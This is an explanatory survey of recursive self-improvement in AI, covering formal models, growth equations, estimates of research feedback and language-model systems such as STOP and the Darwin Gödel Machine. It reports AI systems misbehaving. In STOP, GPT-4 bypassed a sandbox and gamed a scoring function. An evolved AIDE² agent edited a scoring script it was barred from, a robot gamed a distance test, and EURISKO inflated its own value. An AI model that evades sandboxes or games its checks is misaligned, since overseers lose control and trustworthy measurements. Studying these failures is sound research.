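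In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy added that the systems' goals would converge too, because almost any system benefits from gathering resources and preserving itself. But systems can share these intermediate goals and still have opposite final goals, just as two chess players both want to keep their pieces but want different results.

Theorists have not agreed on a replacement for this hypothesis. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 working group that tried to list the conditions under which people should go ahead with RSI. Proposals ranged from better cybersecurity to stopping an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thought they differed so much because the members had different outcomes in mind, and argued that there are still no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely results.

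### Wang's model

Wang's 2018 model is more modest, and everything in it is explicit. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program, and the system switches only to programs with better scores. Wang illustrates the model with four programs:

| Current program | Chance of producing program 1, 2, 3, 4 | Expected steps to program 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the best) | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0 |
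| 2 | 75%, 0%, 25%, 0% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0%, 58%, 0%, 42% | 3.06 |

If program 3 kept trying until it produced program 1 directly, it would need four steps on average. Because the system can switch to program 2, which is a better producer, the average falls to 2.67. The scores in the last column and the switches the system makes depend on each other. Wang avoided this circularity by starting with the best program and repeatedly adding the remaining program with the fewest expected steps.

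He then simulated sets of 2 to 2²⁰ programs, doubling the number each time and repeating each size ten times. The first program in each set produced all programs with equal probability, and every other program could produce only a random selection of 10 to 100. The number of steps grew logarithmically with the size of the set, so each doubling added a roughly constant number of steps. Random guessing would take twice as long with each doubling and need about a million tries for the largest set. In 100 runs on one set of that size, the system reached the best program every time.

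This is the clearest formal example of a process that improves its own ability to improve, but the improvement depends almost entirely on the score. Computing the score requires knowing in advance which program is best and how likely each program is to produce every other, and it takes longer than checking all the programs. Wang suspected that a practical score would be noisy or biased and left the effects to later research.

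### Whether a program can judge every improvement

In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues asked how well a practical procedure could judge improvements. They considered a *gate*, an automatic procedure that takes the current program and a proposed replacement, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

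They proved that no gate can do this for all programs. To keep the proof simple, they called a program good if it outputs 1 when given 0, and bad otherwise. Let *p* be a bad program, and suppose that a perfect gate exists. Now write a program *q* that runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*) and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. It is bad, and the gate has accepted a replacement that is no improvement.
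- If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. It is good, and the gate has rejected an improvement.

A standard theorem about self-reference guarantees that someone can write such a *q*, and the gate fails either way. As Moser and colleagues say, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem for a gate that judges candidates one at a time. They also prove that an easier task is impossible. No procedure can always find an improvement in a set of proposals that contains one, without ever returning a proposal that isn't an improvement, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. *q* exists even if the gate's code is hidden, though hiding the code may stop somebody from finding it.

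A gate can easily meet either half of the ideal alone, by rejecting every replacement to avoid bad ones or accepting every replacement to avoid missing good ones. A gate that requires proof, like the Gödel machine's, is safe if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that *q* is better than *p*, it has to prove that *p* is bad. Some programs are bad because they run forever, and no proof system can prove this for all of them. The result applies to a score with no time limit, so Schmidhuber's reply about limited lifetimes is still partly valid.

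Time limits remove the impossibility. If the gate runs each of a fixed number of candidates for at most *T* steps and judges them by what they do in that time, it can find an improvement by this measure whenever there is one. The program *q* is no longer a counterexample, because it has to run the gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than *T* steps.

But a gate with a time limit can approve a steady decline. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, each version handles some tasks quickly, solves others correctly but too slowly for the gate to notice, and fails the rest. With ten tasks it runs as follows:

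| Version | Solved quickly (what the gate counts) | Solved slowly | Failed | Really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate cannot detect lost abilities, so it accepts all five updates even though the final program solves half as many tasks as the first. Unlike EURISKO's heuristic H59, which raised its own value by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries, none of these programs interferes with the scoring.

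Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover a gate that involves a person's judgement, because it isn't fully automatic. This exception offers limited reassurance, because the same proof would apply if a computer could in principle simulate that judgement, and a person with an hour to review each update also has a time limit. Their more practical suggestion is to use a short limit for most updates and retest the current program with a longer one from time to time, which would reveal the lost tasks in the table. They leave open how fast a program could decline between retests if the proposals adapted to the schedule.

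## Growth models of self-improvement

A program could judge every proposed change correctly and still take a century to find the next good one. An argument for an intelligence explosion therefore has to show that as systems get better, their ability to improve themselves grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement. I. J. Good assumed this. Later writers expressed it as a rate of return and then as an equation, and by 2026 economists had begun to estimate the equation's parameters.

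### From an induction to a rate of growth

Chalmers's version of the argument is a mathematical induction. If the proportionality thesis holds and each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after the hundred steps he considers, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

The induction does not specify how long each generation takes. A hundred generations take a little over eight years if each lasts a month, and a century if each lasts a year. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum post, expresses the thesis as an equation about time, in which a system that has made twice as many upgrades to its code makes new ones twice as fast. The solution is exponential growth with a constant doubling time, as with compound interest, and whether it counts as an "explosion" depends on the growth rate.

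Hall also treated self-improvement as an investment. In *Engineering Utopia* (2008) he argued that a young AI would do better to specialise in what it was good at and buy everything else. To use invented figures, if a year of work on itself would make an AI 5% more productive, and a year of paid work would earn enough to buy chips and software that made it 30% more productive, it should choose the paid work. Thousands of firms improve the products on the market, and one program would struggle to keep up with them. Hall also thought that stories of an overnight takeoff were circular, because the machine in them has superhuman design ability from the start. Yampolskiy called this problem "a kind of 'Catch 22'". Hall's comparison with the market is weaker if the AI can run as a million copies, since together they would amount to a large industry.

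Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about the same point in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. Hanson expected many small innovations spread across the economy, so that no single project would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to rewrite itself would either stall or take off, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

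In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky named the quantity in dispute the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. If returns fall sharply, the process fizzles out. If they hold roughly steady, it continues at a regular pace, which he called combustion. If they are high enough, it becomes an explosion. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the return curve, but he wanted people on each side to write theirs down so that others could test it against the evolution of the human brain, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs.

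Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote the idea as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, people supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power rises with intelligence. If the two rise in proportion, the result depends on recalcitrance:

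- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the formula gives infinite intelligence at a finite date.

The ratio is useful for sorting disagreements, but it can't predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance separately, because otherwise its value can be chosen to make the equation hold.

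### The research equation

Economists already had a measurable version. In 1995 Charles Jones modelled how research produces new technology, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applied his model to AI. Let *A* be software efficiency, so that *A* doubles when the same result takes half as much computing. Let *R* be the amount of research under way. Then

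growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If it is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

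These exponents determine *r*, the returns to research. When λ is 1, the equation implies that *A*^β grows in proportion to cumulative research, so *A* doubles 1/β times for each doubling of cumulative research. More generally, if research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research, so *r* = λ/β.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, and progress slows. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives

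growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows examples in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 (*r* = 2) | β = 1 (*r* = 1) | β = 1.5 (*r* = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second doubling | 0.71 years | 1 year | 1.41 years |
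| Third doubling | 0.50 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 1 year | 22.6 years |
| All ten | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

In the left-hand column, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 3.4 years. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), probably no one in the field expects this to happen. Researchers who use such models think the models could describe a long period of progress before something else takes over.

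The right-hand column still describes self-improvement. Given the same starting software, a later system would make faster progress than an earlier one because it runs more researchers on the same chips. It would pass a swap test and meet Yampolskiy's modest standard. His demanding standard, which requires that improvements don't shrink, corresponds roughly to an *r* of at least 1. Much of the argument about whether RSI is possible is therefore about the size of *r*.

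### What the equation leaves out

The derivation assumes that more AI researchers mean proportionately more research. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the number of chips is fixed, extra researchers may have to wait to use them.

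If research depends equally on labour and experimental computing, doubling the labour alone increases research by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Research then rises only with the square root of *A*, and growth accelerates only if *r* is above 2. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, extra labour eventually adds nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could make up for scarce computing in one of their models, but not in the other, which took account of the growing size of the most advanced AI models. The difference matters because more efficient software reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, but this doesn't help if useful experiments have to grow along with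 the AI models.

Tasks that AI can't do cause a similar problem. If people still have to do 10% of the work in each project, and nobody can do it in parallel with the rest, even infinitely fast AI can speed the project up only tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that uneven abilities could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI learns to do one of them with a hundredth of the computing. The total falls to 50.5%, so efficiency has not quite doubled, and further improvements to that process will achieve almost nothing.

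Efficiency is also not the same as intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the basic model a "labour explosion" because it produces ever more researchers of the same ability. The paper describes the model as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the model may overstate the efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped most at large scales. In an extreme case, new algorithms would not help until someone built a bigger computer to run them.

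A software model also omits feedback through hardware and the economy. Better AI could help design chips, or earn the money to buy more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion in software from one that includes chip technology and one that includes the whole industrial base. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a simple simulation. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a mathematical singularity within six years. Together, the loops could sustain themselves even if each were too weak to do so alone. New factories and power stations take years to build, so the loops through hardware and the economy run more slowly than one confined to software.

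### Thorstad's objections

In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad made a systematic case against sustained explosive growth. He argued that the claim that such growth will occur is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, which its defenders had not supplied. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites him when it calls sustained hyperbolic growth (the left-hand column of the table) "a strong assumption".

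Thorstad's main empirical argument is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues had found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This refutes the idea that technology improves at a steady rate without more researchers. But the research equation already accounts for this effect, because a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

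The same figures can also support the opposite view. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Although chip research became much harder, each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of transistors, which gives an *r* of roughly 5, far above 1. This value doesn't carry over directly to AI software, and progress in chip design depends on factories as well as ideas. Still, evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to show that self-improvement will slow down.

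Thorstad also argued that growth would run into bottlenecks, since the slowest necessary part of a process limits the whole. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. This shifts the disagreement to the speed of automation, and a single task that resists automation could still limit growth.

Another objection is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly constant rate while their hardware improved exponentially. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, made a similar argument on its blog in 2018. CITP considered it "very plausible" that machine design would have the same diminishing returns as chess, and put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

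But how modest the gains look depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithmic. A program that gains 400 points multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also weakens Chalmers's induction, which he acknowledged depends on the scale. The research equation partly avoids the problem by measuring how much research a system gets done.

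Thorstad was also unconvinced by Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom had suggested, for instance, that a machine might suddenly become much more capable by reading everything on the internet or moving to a larger computer. A machine can do these things only once or a few times, so they are better reasons to expect a jump than sustained growth. A large enough jump would matter a great deal in practice, but it would not meet the demanding standard.

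### Physical limits and cycle times

Thorstad's last objection is that physical resources are finite. Physicists have derived limits on computation from factors such as the speed of light, quantum noise and the gravitational constant. On some tasks, performance reaches its maximum before those limits matter. Computers have already solved checkers, as Yampolskiy notes, so more intelligence cannot improve on a player that already plays perfectly.

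A ceiling on its own gives almost no information about how fast growth will be. Suppose that software efficiency can rise by a factor of a trillion before it reaches its ceiling, which takes about 40 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, then under the equation efficiency reaches the ceiling in about 3.4 years when β is 0.5, and in about 2.5 million years when β is 1.5. In practice, growth would probably slow well before the ceiling. According to *From AGI to ASI*, obstacles will probably bend such a curve into an S-shape, but the point at which they take effect is unknown.

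The time each round of improvement takes may matter sooner. Real systems improve in rounds, but the research equation treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the *generation time* and proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each round takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount.

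Solomonoff's 1985 model reached infinity because each doubling of speed halved the time to the next. In reality, generation times range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. The short cycles affect only a small part of the system, and their gains would probably run out quickly. Longer cycles are likely to have a minimum length.

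If the time between generations reaches a minimum while each generation still multiplies efficiency by a constant factor, growth would speed up during the transition from human to machine researchers, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. Progress could still be dramatic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, which would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

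### Estimates of the feedback loop

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, used the history of software to estimate *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, ran a simulation using a median *r* of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Without more chips, self-improvement slows sharply at 0.4 and speeds up dramatically at 3.6. The median is above the threshold of 1, but the data do little to rule out either result.

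An earlier model of Davidson's gave a similarly wide range of estimates. According to a comment on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, it predicted a median of 2.9 years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough for growth to accelerate by itself, while AI does only part of the research. Growth does so if the product of three quantities is above 1: *r*, how much a gain in efficiency raises AI's capabilities, and how much a gain in capabilities raises research effort. In the simple model, where research rises in proportion to efficiency, the last two multiply to 1 and only *r* remains.

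They set *r* at about 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had been growing roughly threefold a year. For capabilities they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For progress to continue at the same rate without more staff or chips, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

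There is little evidence on the actual figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. If the gain rose from nothing to fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey very likely overstates the gain. Labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not currently self-sustaining.

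The conclusion is sensitive to the value of *r*. Their paper lists several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows the results of applying their method to each estimate, keeping everything else the same.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r* | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
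| 2.5× (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (the value they used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the survey figure would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster and efficiency isn't, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

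The average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If AI gave researchers no benefit during the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain during the last 8, each of the last 8 points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be increasing.

Two of them described the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a July research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's 15 September version still presents the calibration as very rough.

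Later that month, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) to argue that the loop is much further from the threshold and would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. With the survey figure of 9%, less than a doubling in strength would be enough.

Most of this gap could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps. In the model, the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak if research is only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive after the 16-point rise. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would make the loop about 3.6 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. His figure is therefore reasonable if the engineers at Anthropic greatly overestimated their gains. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, notes that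 forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and calls for better data.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derived a similar threshold, expressed as a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by the added difficulty of further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise later productivity by 6%, but half of that gain is lost in testing and building the next system, and further progress becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 3/2, or 1.5. Since this is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones.

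In this model, more money or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is not evidence that the loop sustains itself. Conversely, a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress. If several laboratories learn enough from one another, they can be above the threshold together when each is below it alone.

Burtsev simulated the model with different strengths of feedback. He placed human-level AI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence 80% of the way there. He also assumed that an improvement takes six months to affect later research.

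| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback changes the second interval far more than the first. Even at a strength of 0.5, where the reproduction number never reaches 1, feedback shortens the second interval by about 19 years. Burtsev chose these strengths to illustrate different kinds of growth, and he acknowledges that nobody has measured them directly. His table therefore shows how much the intervals depend on the strength of the feedback, but not which strength is most realistic.

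Better measurements would help, but measurements over a short period can't establish where the process will end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a system that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, rising growth rates lead to infinity at a finite date. But if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month, the system grows faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity. The paper suggests that laboratories should also report how long each cycle of improvement takes, especially for the main stages of training.

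## Programs that rewrite themselves with language models

EURISKO's edits to its own control code always caused bugs. A language model makes far fewer of these mistakes because it has learned from a huge amount of existing code what working programs look like. A programmer can show it a program, describe what the program should do better and ask for a new version. Levin search can't use such a description, since it tries programs in an order unrelated to the goal. Many of the model's suggestions are still bad, but enough of them work that a program can test each one and keep the best. It doesn't have to prove beforehand that a change will help, which the original Gödel machine had to do.

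These systems usually combine a language model with ordinary code around it, called a *scaffold* or harness. The scaffold writes the model's instructions, gives it tools and controls how its answers are used. Most self-modification has started with the scaffold because it is easy to read and edit, while changing the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) takes a lot of computation.

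The field is young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. Nearly all describe systems that improve against a fixed, external measure while people check the results or approve the changes. Very few describe systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review.

### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied a scaffold to itself. Their *seed improver* was a short program that takes a solution to some task and a function for scoring solutions, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver's own score is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Since the improver is also a piece of code with a score, it can work on itself:

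*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*u*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*),

where *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *u* is the function that scores improvers and *L* is the language model.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. In five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The average fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 (12%) produced an improvement of at least 3%.

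GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early in a search and becomes stricter later. Zelikman and colleagues also tested an improver from the fourth round on five new kinds of task, and it beat the seed improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

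Both improvers began with the same initial solutions, so this was a swap test. With GPT-4, STOP arguably met the modest standard. However, the test compared only how well the improvers solved puzzles, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can get better at that without getting better at producing further improvers. They also say that STOP is not full RSI, because the language model never changes, and they do not think its scaffolds are better than those that experts write by hand.

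STOP also had the same problem as EURISKO, whose heuristic H59 had raised its own value without doing anything useful. One generated program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring function gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. In 42 of 10,000 attempts to improve the seed improver, GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed the sandbox, a restriction on what the code could do while the scoring function tested it. Comments in the code typically gave efficiency as the reason. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

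### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept one improver at a time and tested it on small puzzles. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code in a software project. Changing the agent's own code is also a coding task, so they assumed that an agent that gets better at coding will get better at changing itself. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks based on real problems in Python projects, each round worked as follows:

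1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents attempt another 140, for a total of 200.

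After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the other tasks was probably even smaller.

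The new features let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single string instead of rewriting the file, and make several attempts and have a language model choose the best. They also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search had not used. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

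To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, and it finished behind the full system. Another version, which always modified the latest working agent, also did worse. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

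The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. The comparison with a frozen improver is good evidence that changing the improver helped over the whole run, which suggests the system met the modest standard. However, the comparison is not a swap test, because after the first few rounds the two versions were working on different agents.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported flaws in SWE-bench. It had reviewed 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The score of 50% is therefore a poor measure of how many such problems the agent could solve. The rise from 20% is more reliable, because both agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But an agent that makes several attempts also gives the model more chances to recall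 a solution it has already seen.

The assumption that agents that code better are also better at changing themselves is doubtful too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's review of studies of self-improving AI, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), reports that an agent's own score can diverge from its descendants' performance. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants.

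### AlphaEvolve and SEAL

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to programs, then runs automatic tests to select the best ones. It found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips, according to *From AGI to ASI*. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, and AlphaEvolve's developers reported that it had sped up part of the training of the language models it uses.

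This feedback loop is real but indirect, because people chose the problems, wrote the tests and decided to use the results. Faster training saves computing power, but it doesn't by itself make the next model better at making improvements, since people may not use that computing power to train a more capable model. The claim that AlphaEvolve found better algorithms is strong, since anyone can check whether an algorithm is correct and fast, but a better algorithm doesn't show that AlphaEvolve became better at finding them. In the terms used for the compiler, most of the improvement was in the output rather than the optimiser.

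SEAL (2025), short for Self-Adapting Language Models, changes the weights that STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine left unchanged. The model writes its own training data and then trains on it. A second training process rewards the model when this data raises its score after training, so it can learn to write more useful data. The improver therefore gets better, but people supply the tests and the rule for learning from rewards, and neither changes. SEAL resembles Hochreiter's network in this respect. It meets the modest standard only if one extra level of learning is enough. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* adds that the quality of the data or rewards that the system generates limits the gains from this kind of training.

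### Systems of 2026

Later systems made more of the improvement process editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a system that can rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. This removes one of the fixed parts, but the system's edits may not improve the procedure. Hyperagents did better when its improver could change than when its developers froze the improver. The developers also moved its later improver to new tasks, but they moved the later task-solving agent with it, so we can't tell which of the two caused the gain.

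The Mendel Gödel Machine evolves the scaffold of a coding agent. On the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the agent's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. On two benchmarks outside the search, the evolved scaffold gained 10 and 13.3 percentage points, while a comparison scaffold evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of them. These results support the claim that the Mendel Gödel Machine produces a better coding agent, although the gain on the search tasks was three to four times as large as the gain elsewhere.

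The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its graders as well as its programs. To keep the graders from becoming steadily more lenient, it checks each replacement against fixed objective results or human labels. This check is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to score the finished system. One evolved program writes mathematical proofs, and a panel that included the system's own grader rated the program's proofs above those of a human-designed baseline. Without that grader, the evolved program scored 4.03 and the baseline 4.08.

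AIDE² is a research agent that improves research agents. Its developers tested a discovered agent and a human-designed one as the improver, running each three times from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive. One evolved agent also changed a scoring script that it was not supposed to be able to access.

Other results are closer to what Yampolskiy expected of weak self-improvement. ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings, gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. Its gains shrank almost as fast as the self-applied compiler's, so the run doesn't meet the demanding standard, though it might meet the modest one.

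In a robotics study by Jiaming Wang, a robot went through 123 rounds and kept new skills only if they passed a series of tests. It never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn. One test counted a reach as successful if it ended within a set distance of the target, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. People also had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every skill the robot kept.

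### What the studies measured

Chen and colleagues collected these results while studying how well researchers support their claims about RSI. They searched a large preprint server for papers up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 tested a working improvement loop, and 90 of those called their own system RSI. They gave one of the 90, the 2013 paper on AERA, the lowest of five grades for evidence because it contained no measurement of whether the system's changes helped.

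The most common kind of evidence supports product claims. Of the 90 studies, 81 tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used to develop it, but only 54 clearly used tasks that had played no part in choosing among versions. This matters because a program that keeps whichever version gets the best of many noisy scores will seem to improve even if it hasn't. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the errors in the scores are independent, a program that tries 99 useless changes will accept about four of them by luck. Its final score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations.

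The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much luck could have contributed to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. Suppose that all 80 new agents were no better than the first, and that each solved 20% of tasks on average. The standard deviation on a 60-task test would be about 5 percentage points, and the best score would exceed the first agent's by about 12 or 13 points. On a 200-task test, the gap would be about 7 points. The reported gain was 30 points, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

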